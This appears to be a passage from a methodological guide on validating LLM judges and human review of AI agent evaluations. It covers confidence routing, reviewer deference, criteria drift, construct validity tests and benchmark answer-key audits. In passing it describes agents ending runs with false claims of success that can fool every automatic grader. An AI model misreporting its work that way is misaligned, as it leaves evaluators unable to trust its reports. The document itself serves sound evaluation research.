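To get the last row, the team has to apply the rates to the runs nobody reviewed. If it only changed the verdicts in its sample, it would still report about 42%.

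### Sending doubtful runs to people

A random sample includes many runs that are easy for the judge. To save reviewers' time, evaluators can instead send them the runs on which several judges disagree or one judge has low confidence. With the panel in *CUARewardBench*, for example, people would need to review only about a third of the runs.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to set the confidence threshold. Their judges choose the better of two chat answers or summaries. A judge keeps its verdict only if its confidence is at least λ, and the evaluators want

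P(judge agrees with humans | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of disagreement they will tolerate. To find λ, they take a few hundred comparisons with human labels and start with a threshold close to 1. At each step they count how often the judge disagrees with people above the threshold, and calculate an upper confidence bound for the true disagreement rate. They lower the threshold until just before this bound exceeds α.

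Suppose 200 labelled comparisons are above a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 10%, but the 90% upper bound is about 13%. The threshold is acceptable if α is 0.15 and too low if α is 0.10. Using the bound helps the team avoid choosing a threshold that looked good by luck.

In Jung and colleagues' system, when a cheap judge's confidence is low, the comparison goes to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge's confidence is also low, the system gives no verdict. It doesn't send these cases to people, but a team could.

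A test on Chatbot Arena used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in sequence, with a target of 85% agreement with human labels. The sequence gave verdicts on 63.2% of comparisons and agreed with the human label on 85.8% of those, whereas GPT-4 agreed on about 78% when it judged every comparison. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met its target 91% of the time, just above the required 90%.

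The financial saving depends on the method used to estimate each judge's confidence. Asking GPT-4 to state its confidence produced overconfident estimates, so Jung and colleagues prompted each judge five times, using examples of a different annotator's preferences each time, and averaged the results. On AlpacaEval, another set of chat comparisons, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 0.22 to 0.10. Most of the improvement remained when they gave the examples random labels (0.11), so it seems to come mainly from averaging over varied prompts. The whole sequence of judges cost 2.8 times as much as prompting GPT-4 once per comparison when each judge received five prompts, but about a third less when each received one.

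If people labelled everything the judges skipped, they would handle 368 of every 1,000 comparisons, and these would be harder than average. In a test with a 90% target, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on the skipped comparisons, compared with 90.2% on the others. A single reviewer's verdict is therefore least dependable on the cases this kind of routing sends to people, so it may be worth having two or three people review each one.

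About 90 of the 632 automatic verdicts would still disagree with the human label, and no reviewer would see them. This is within the guarantee, which permits an error rate of up to α among the accepted verdicts. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so the errors could fall mostly on one agent or one kind of failure.

For agents, the main blind spot is the run on which every automatic grader is confidently wrong. If the transcript ends with a false claim that the refund went through, several judges may believe it, and neither disagreement nor low confidence will send the run to a person. (Jung and colleagues found that their guarantee held when they set the thresholds on some chat models and tested them on others, but they did not test it on agents' runs.)

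Suppose, in the 1,000-run example, that routing sends people 300 doubtful runs containing 100 of the 200 false passes and 23 of the 33 false fails. Correcting these errors lowers the reported rate from 50% to 42%, which is still 9 points too high. A random sample of 100 from the other 700 runs would contain about 14 false passes, enough to show that the confident verdicts need correcting too. A team that uses routing should therefore reserve some of its reviewers' time for runs the rules don't select.

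### Reviewers who see the judge's verdict

A reviewer who sees the judge's "pass" and fluent explanation may look less hard for a failure. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people relied too much on AI systems. *OSWorld-Pro* reports a similar problem with human labels, where reviewers who started from an annotator's work struggled to check all of it.

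Reviewers who sometimes defer to the judge can miss many of its errors. Suppose people review all 1,000 runs in the example, but accept the judge's verdict without checking on a random half of them. They find only 100 of the 200 false passes and about half of the false fails, so the reported rate ends at 42%. The evaluation looks fully reviewed and well validated because they agree with the judge on 88% of runs, although careful reviewers would have agreed on 77%.

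Hiding the judge's verdict avoids this, but also hides an explanation that might direct the reviewer to an important tool call. A good compromise is to have reviewers record their own verdict first, then show them the judge's reasoning and let them revise. The team should keep both verdicts. If reviewers must see the judge's verdict from the start, the team can measure their deference by including some runs with known outcomes and deliberately wrong verdicts, then counting how many of those verdicts the reviewers catch.

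### Criteria that change during grading

Reviewers can also change their minds about what counts as a good run. Shankar and colleagues observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps people build graders. GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each, either as code or as prompts for a judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then selects the checks that best match those marks.

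In a study by Shankar and colleagues, nine people who build products with language models graded outputs from a model that had to extract the names of well-known people and organisations from a set of 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out those criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift. One participant who had chosen criteria before grading anything said afterwards, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first".

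A study of nine people in single sessions can show that drift happens but not how many verdicts it usually changes. Drift could still affect a comparison of agents. Suppose reviewers grade agent A's runs first, and halfway through agent B's they decide that a refund reply must say when the money will arrive. Agent B now faces a stricter standard than agent A did. Mixing the two agents' runs in random order would spread the change over both, and regrading the earlier runs would remove it.

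Some criteria occur to people only when they see a particular output, so a rubric fixed before anyone reads a run can miss them. But a team that revises the rubric after seeing the scores could, even unintentionally, revise it in favour of its own agent. Developing the rubric on pilot runs that don't count towards the result can reduce both problems. If a later agent fails in a new way that calls for another criterion, the judge and the reviewers should apply the new rubric to the earlier agents too.

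EvalGen's results also show that human control over the graders doesn't guarantee good ones. In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues gave the tool 16 human grades for each of two tasks. For product descriptions, the checks it chose caught 73% of the bad outputs but also failed 39% of the good ones. For summaries of medical calls, the checks failed only 10% of the good outputs but caught just a third of the bad ones. The nine participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7, on a scale starting at 1, for how well the checks matched their own grades.

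### Reading a description of human review

*HAS-Bench* is useful practice in telling these arrangements apart, because several activities in the paper involve people or sound as if they do.

| Activity | Who does it | What they examine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part in the runs | GPT-4.1, playing the human user | The agent's questions, drafts and requests | Carried out |
| Checking the benchmark | Four people, three per task | 79 task scenarios | Carried out; 72 passed |
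| Auditing failures | An LLM judge | 13 tasks that the agent failed when the user stepped in unprompted | Carried out |
| Auditing the judge | Two people per item and a third to settle disagreements | 600 of the judge's scores | Planned; no results |

The human check of the scenarios is substantial, with 237 separate reviews of whether each task was realistic, consistent and possible to evaluate. The 91.1% pass rate is for the tasks and doesn't measure how often GPT-4.1, which is also the default judge, scores a run correctly. The team has a general rule that scenarios failing the model reviewers' checks need repair or removal, but gives no separate rule for the seven that failed the human check.

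The audit of the judge would address that question. It covers six kinds of score, including whether the agent's actions were safe and whether it used the feedback it received. The design is sensible. For example, it balances safe and unsafe actions so that a judge can't do well by calling everything safe. But the audit appears to be only planned, although the description is in the present tense and could be mistaken for a report of finished work. Its table is titled "Human audit plan", and the last column names the statistics to calculate without giving values. Elsewhere the team calls agreement between humans and the judge a "complementary" target and reports only the scenario check. Until figures appear, readers should treat the judge as unaudited.

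The plan also sets no level of agreement below which the team would change the judge or withdraw its scores. If the team follows the plan as written, the audit will measure the judge's errors but not supervise the judge.

### What a report must state

A report should state who reviewed which runs and how the team chose them, since reviewing only the runs the judge failed can make the score less accurate. It should also state whether the reviewers could see the judge's verdict, whether they could open the environment, and what else they saw. It should count the changes from pass to fail and from fail to pass separately, because "23 verdicts changed" could describe a judge that is too lenient, too strict or both. If no verdicts changed, readers need the other details to decide whether the judge was accurate or the reviewers deferred to it. The report should also state what the team did with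 the findings.

A short paragraph like the following would be enough for the 1,000-run example. Two refund specialists who had not worked on the agent independently reviewed 50 random passes and 50 random fails, and settled disagreements by discussion. They read the transcripts and checked the refund database, but did not see the judge's verdicts. They failed 20 of the runs the judge had passed, and passed 3 of the runs it had failed. The team therefore reported a success rate of 33%, plus or minus 7 points, instead of the judge's 50%. It also gave the judge access to the refund records before the next evaluation.

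## Testing whether the score measures what it claims to

A paper doesn't show that its agent scores are valid just by reporting that it combined an LLM judge, outcome checks and human raters. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) accept that combining human judges, LLM judges and other data makes a finding more credible, but caution that it doesn't prove any one judge valid. Concluding that the score is valid requires at least five more premises.

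| Missing premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The graders scored the same runs for the same quality | People rated politeness while the judge scored refunds |
| The criterion is sound | The rules in Lù and colleagues' web study missed 44% of the successes |
| The graders' errors are sufficiently independent | Kohli's nine judges carried about as much information as two |
| The results extend to the agents and tasks reported | A team audits the judge on one agent and then ranks five |
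| Somebody tested the score that the paper reports | The audit covers the judge, but the headline figure also depends on a database check |

The combined score can be badly wrong even when an audit of the judge goes well. Suppose an agent handles 60% of tasks correctly, and a run counts as a success only if the judge and the database check both pass it. The judge passes 95% of good runs. The check passes only 75% of them because it rejects some valid alternatives. If neither grader ever passes a bad run and their errors are independent, the reported success rate is 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.75, or 43%. In an audit of the judge alone, the judge would agree with people on 97% of runs. To find the problem, the team has to have raters label whole runs and compare those labels with the final pass or fail.

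### Telling two qualities apart

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl considered qualities such as anxiety, for which no single measurement counts as the right answer. They proposed testing whether the scores behave as a theory of the quality predicts. For policy compliance, an evaluator could predict that an agent's score will fall when developers remove the policy from its prompt and stay the same when its replies become friendlier. If friendlier replies raise the score, it partly measures tone.

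Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a more specific test in 1959. A score should correlate well with other measures of the same quality, and less well with measures of different qualities. To check both, evaluators need to measure at least two qualities by at least two methods. The invented correlations below are for 100 runs of the airline agent, each scored by a judge and a human rater for task success and policy compliance.

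| | Judge: success | Judge: policy | Human: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: policy** | 0.75 | | |
| **Human: success** | 0.55 | 0.45 | |
| **Human: policy** | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The judge's success and policy scores correlate with each other at 0.75, but with the rater's matching scores at only 0.55 and 0.40. The rater's own two scores correlate at only 0.30, which suggests that runs often succeeded without complying with policy, or complied without succeeding. The judge isn't separating success from compliance, and both of its scores may reflect a single overall assessment of each run. A paper that published only its correlations with the rater would seem to have moderate evidence for both scores.

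The judge's policy score also correlates slightly better with the rater's success score (0.45) than with the rater's policy score (0.40). That difference could easily be chance, since with 100 runs the 95% interval around 0.40 is about 0.22 to 0.55. The interval around 0.75 is about 0.65 to 0.82, so chance is a much less plausible explanation for the judge's failure to separate the two qualities.

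If every successful run in the sample also followed the policy, the scores for task success and policy compliance would correlate strongly even with a perfect judge. Evaluators therefore need runs in which the agent refunded the right amount without checking eligibility, and runs in which it followed every rule but got the amount wrong. The database check could serve as a third method of measuring task success.

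Michael Kane, another theorist of educational and psychological testing, treats validity as an argument for a particular interpretation and use of a score. An airline deciding whether to deploy an agent would have to argue that the scores are right for the runs it tested, that those runs represent the wider set of tasks, that success with simulated customers carries over to real ones, and that the expected performance is good enough to justify deployment. An audit of the judge, even a favorable one, supports only the first of these claims.

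### Changing the text and watching the verdict

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested judges by editing what they read. (This is not the team behind *KnowU-Bench*, or the one that derived the optimal weighting for prediction-powered inference.) Some edits should leave the verdict alone and others should change it. The team calculated two rates for each judge:

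S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

S and R are both necessary because a judge can do perfectly on one and fail the other. A judge that passes everything never changes its verdict, so its S is a perfect 1 but its R is 0. The scores are swapped for a judge that reverses its verdict after every edit.

The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some of the meaningful edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain by deleting a word such as "may" or adding one such as "substantially". The harmless edits changed formatting, word order or formality.

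One model wrote the edits, a model from a second family checked that the facts had stayed the same, and the LLM judges came from other families. Three people then compared each pair of sentences, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. If a model had decided which edits were meaningful, the study would have measured agreement between models, including any blind spots they share.

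Human annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits intended to be meaningful, but only 96 of the 190 intended to be harmless. Chen and colleagues dropped two categories of harmless edit, padding and added description, because the annotators didn't agree closely enough on whether those edits changed the claim.

The seven judges graded the sentences on a scale, and the team chose a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or above. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the meaningful changes. The results for three of the judges show that S is a poor predictor of R.

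| Judge | Verdict unchanged after harmless edits (S) | Verdict changed after meaningful edits (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |

Claude and DeepSeek were about equally stable, but Claude responded to more than twice as many real changes. Llama was the most stable of the three but responded to hardly any real changes. On average, the judges caught 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", and only 21% of edits that removed a hedge.

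The cut-offs partly account for the high stability, so the finding is how low R was at that level of stability. A judge may also have lowered its grade in response to a change without crossing the cut-off, which would count as no response. All seven judges were relatively small or inexpensive models, and a flagship model might do better. The study covers four domains but doesn't report results for each, so readers can't tell whether the pattern holds in all of them. The abstract reports that prompting for accuracy affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite directions, but the body lists this experiment as not yet done.

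None of the texts were agent runs, but the method would suit them. Evaluators could take the transcript of a correct refund, change the amount in the tool's response or delete the eligibility lookup, and check whether the judge's verdict changes. They could then reword the closing message and check that the verdict stays the same. Mohammadi's planted faults already provide edits that should change the verdict. The rest of the transcript must be consistent with each edit, or the judge might detect the tampering instead of the fault.

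### Labels that a judge could match without understanding

Agreement with human labels can also be weak evidence if a much simpler grader would agree with them nearly as often. Chen and colleagues tested this on public datasets where labels indicate which of two responses is better. They trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length, punctuation and short character sequences. Random guessing would match 50% of the labels.

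| Label set | Labels reproduced from surface features |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

These results show that a judge could match 55% to 67% of the labels without assessing the quality of the responses, so only agreement above that level is evidence that it did. They don't show that LLM judges actually rely on surface features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that short character sequences carry a little meaning, so the classifiers had some information about content. Their accuracy was closest to chance on RM-Bench, probably because its designers varied the style of both the better and the worse responses.

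A judge might agree with human raters on most agent runs largely because it favors short ones. Failed runs are often long, because a stuck agent keeps trying. Suppose the rule "pass any run of fewer than 30 steps" agrees with the raters on 80% of an audit sample, and the judge agrees with them on 84%. Evaluators can't tell from this sample whether the judge read every tool call carefully or mostly counted steps. They could report the simple rule's agreement beside the judge's, and compare the judge with the raters separately on short and long runs.

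### A score that counted reports as mistakes

A judge can follow its instructions well and still measure the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a case where this problem seems to have produced most of an experiment's apparent effect.

Three agents planned a trip together: a planner, a booking agent and an advisor. The experimenter gave the booking agent instructions naming the wrong destination. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another, called full broadcast, each agent received everything the others wrote. A judge then flagged which of six facts about the trip each output contradicted. The share of facts flagged rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with full broadcast. Broadcasting seemed to have spread the booking agent's error to its teammates.

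The judge had instructions to count any incompatible statement. If the planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task said Barcelona, the judge flagged the destination, even though the planner had noticed the error and hadn't adopted it. Broadcasting gave the planner and the advisor many more chances to write such sentences.

Rodrigues had three judges from different companies reread the outputs. For each fact, the judges recorded whether the output stated a wrong value as its own, attributed a wrong value to another source, gave the correct value or didn't mention the fact. The table shows the majority labels as shares of all the facts checked.

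| Wrong value | No messages | Full broadcast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Either | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |

Almost all of the increase came from agents reporting someone else's error. Under full broadcast, the planner and the advisor produced 50 of the outputs. By majority label, 49 of those 50 attributed the wrong destination to another source, and none asserted it.

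The wrong destination affected two of the six facts, the city and the airport. The planner and the advisor wrote five of every eight outputs that the judge scored. If they had mentioned the error every time with messages and never without them, this effect would have raised the score by 2/6 × 5/8, or 0.208. Their attributed errors on those two facts raised it by 0.204, nearly the maximum possible, even though neither agent adopted the wrong destination.

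The judge's mistakes didn't cancel out in the comparison, because agents can discuss one another's errors only if they read one another's messages.

More judges wouldn't have helped. When Rodrigues counted any mention of a wrong value, as the original judge had, the three new judges also found a large increase (0.200). Each could have perfectly followed the instruction to find outputs that contained a wrong value, but the experiment was meant to identify agents that believed one.

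How broadcasting affects asserted errors remains uncertain. The main comparison had only ten broadcast runs, and nobody has checked the new labels against human ones. The agents' prompts also encouraged them to point out conflicts. In a later experiment with 40 runs per condition and two Claude judges, asserted errors fell by 0.051 if both judges had to agree on an error and rose by 0.016 if one judge's finding was enough. Both changes are far smaller than the original increase of 0.265. With agents built on Llama, two of 40 outputs from the booking agent's teammates asserted the wrong destination.

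Rodrigues also checked whether the new score could detect asserted errors, since a score that never moves would also show no effect of broadcasting. Teams with planted errors scored 0.12 higher than teams without them. Nearly all of that difference came from the booking agent, which was instructed to state the wrong values, so the check doesn't show that the judges would notice if a teammate adopted one of those values.

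An earlier version of the paper claimed, based on older data, that broadcasting spread errors. Rodrigues decided before the rereading what the paper would claim under each possible result, and has withdrawn the earlier claim. In that sense the new evidence served as supervision for the judge, though it didn't come from people.

### What a reliability coefficient describes

Evaluators sometimes defend a judge's scores with a reliability coefficient from educational testing, which is appealing because it often needs no human labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that three such statistics can't isolate the judge's accuracy.

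The simplest is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which applies when a grader marks several yes-or-no criteria on each piece of work:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/V]

Here K is the number of criteria, pⱼ is the share of responses that meet criterion j, and V is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when responses that meet one criterion tend to meet the others.

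KR-20 depends heavily on the responses being scored, even when the judge never makes a mistake. If half the responses meet every criterion and half meet none, KR-20 is 1. If each response instead has a 50% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the other criteria, KR-20 is about 0.

Zhu found the same thing using 210 short science answers, each with a ten-item checklist, which he constructed so that he knew which items each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of them and was wrong on 4.72% of the items. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts. A team that saw only that number might call the judge unreliable, but KR-20 for the correct verdicts was almost the same, at 0.5231. In simulations with the same 4.72% error rate, Zhu varied how much the answers differed in overall quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

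Some errors raise the coefficient. If Claude's errors had occurred at random, KR-20 would have averaged about 0.47, but they clustered within particular answers and questions, which brought it back up to 0.52. A judge that applies one general impression of a run to every criterion could likewise have a higher KR-20 than an accurate judge, though it would do worse on the Campbell–Fiske comparison.

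The other two statistics estimate something about the pass mark, so readers can easily mistake them for the share of correct decisions.

| Measure, at pass marks of 4 to 7 items | Judge's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are correct | 0.90 to 0.96 | 1 |
| Dependability index | 0.52 to 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.68 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.75 to 0.88 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

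The dependability index is based on how far the scores lie from the pass mark, so it isn't the probability that a decision is right. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten checklist items as a sample from a larger set. It helps predict whether a pass would still be a pass with a different checklist, but it counts the choice of items as a source of error even when the judge makes no errors.

Zhu recommends calculating each coefficient on the correct labels as well as on the judge's verdicts. If the two values are similar, the coefficient reveals little about the judge. The judge's error rates were much more informative. It accepted 10.4% of missing items and rejected only 0.1% of present ones. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and a team could rewrite those five. The test used one judge and artificial answers, so these rates won't carry over to other settings,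 but the problem with KR-20 follows from its formula.

Repeating the judge on the same runs has a similar limit: Im's main judge was highly repeatable but passed most of the failed runs.

### Faults in the tasks and answer keys

Every test that uses a criterion assumes that the criterion is mostly right. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) checked that assumption in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* by having an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. (This is not the team behind *OSWorld-Pro* or *MobileJudgeBench*.) The agent read each task's instructions, environment, and tests or reference answer, looking for anything that would make the score wrong. It reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and minor ones in another 15.1%.

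| Type of benchmark | Tasks with a reported major fault |
|---|---|
| Maths | 13.2% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 20.6% |
| Safety and alignment | 42.2% |
| All nine types | 25.7% |

The faults were of three kinds. Some instructions left out information the tests required, such as the sort order for records. Some environments lacked a tool the agent needed to follow the instructions. And some tests rejected valid solutions, accepted bad ones or relied on a wrong answer. Maths benchmarks did best, probably because most of their tasks need only a clear question and a correct number.

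A language model produced these findings, so they need checking too. People reviewed 56 of the major findings from 12 widely used benchmarks and confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least partly. If the 73% rate held throughout the audit, 19% of tasks would have a real major fault. That estimate is rough because the reviewed findings came from only 12 benchmarks and one task can have several findings. The auditor also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently identified 21 faults to fix in its command-line tasks, and a version of the auditor that could also read agents' runs found 14 of them.

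Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on Terminal-Bench 2 and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, by almost 10%. Removing any group of unusually hard tasks would also raise scores, so the human reviews are better evidence that the faults are real.

Faulty answer keys can make a good judge look worse than a bad one. Suppose a key is wrong for 10% of runs. A judge with no errors would agree with the key on 90% of runs, while a judge that made the same mistakes as the key would agree on 100%. A team choosing by agreement would pick the second judge. Wang and colleagues left out benchmarks with subjective scoring, for which a definitive answer key may be impossible to write, so their audit didn't measure how often those benchmarks have faults.

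### When agreement is good evidence

A team can use a judge without first completing a programme of psychological research. If validity depends on how the score is used, a team that uses it for a modest purpose needs only a limited argument to support that use.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether the airline agent's reply states both the refund amount and the arrival time. The team draws 300 runs at random from the agents whose scores it plans to report, and about half the replies omit at least one of the two. Two people label each reply without seeing the judge's verdict. They almost always agree, and the judge's verdict matches their final label on 97% of replies, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

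That is good evidence for using the judge to decide whether replies contain those two facts. The label has a clear meaning, and the raters can see everything they need in the reply. A judge that passed every reply would agree with the raters only about 50% of the time, and the sample represents the runs in question. The judge could still be using some surface clue, but that clue would have to be almost as accurate as reading the reply, so the difference might not matter for routine scoring of similar replies.

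The edit tests are also demanding. A judge that overlooks a deleted "may" in a scientific claim could still be excellent at noticing a missing refund amount. If an agent's real failures are obvious, a team loses little by using a judge that misses subtle ones, at least until the agent improves.

Agreement on a narrow label, such as whether a reply is complete, is evidence only for that label. A complete reply can still state the wrong amount, or promise an arrival time for a refund that doesn't exist. Calling the share of complete replies a "resolution rate" would present it as a measure of whether problems were resolved, without any added evidence.

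### Matching each claim to its evidence

Two invented papers show how much the graders' roles matter. Each tests three airline agents with simulated customers, and each abstract lists an LLM judge, a database check and human raters.

Paper A uses only the judge's verdict on the transcript to determine whether a run succeeded. The database check gives a separate safety score based on whether the agent changed protected customer accounts. People reviewed the test scenarios and rated a sample of replies for politeness.

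In Paper B, a run succeeds only if the judge and the database check both pass it. Two people independently labelled 100 random runs from each agent without seeing the results from the judge or the database check. They first applied the judge's rubric to the material the judge had received, then opened the database and decided whether the whole run had succeeded. They settled disagreements after recording both verdicts. Paper B reports the agents' success rates from these final labels, which were 70%, 66% and 45%.

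| Claim | Evidence it needs | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge follows the rubric | Blind human verdicts using the same rubric and material, with false passes and false fails | None: people rated a different quality | Yes, from the raters' first verdicts |
| The success rate is accurate | Labels for whole runs, from people who can inspect the outcome, on a random sample of each agent's runs | None | Yes, within 9 or 10 points for each agent |
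| The ranking is correct | Such labels for every agent, with an interval for each difference | None | Third place is clear, but the order of the first two is not |
| The score predicts usefulness | Results from real use, such as repeat calls or refunds that staff had to correct | None | None |

The top two agents in Paper B differ by 4 points, which is too small to rank them because the 95% margin for that difference is about 13. The 21-point gap between second and third place is large enough to rank those two agents.

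Paper A could be right about all three agents, but its human ratings and database check don't support its success rates. It could fix this without new kinds of grader by having the people who rated politeness label whole runs instead, with access to the database.

Neither paper can show that a higher score means a more useful agent. To test this, the airline could randomly assign real customers to the three agents and compare how many call back about the same refund. If customers of the agent that scored 70% call back as often as customers of the one that scored 45%, Paper B's scores may still be accurate for its simulated tasks, but they would be a poor basis for choosing which agent to deploy.
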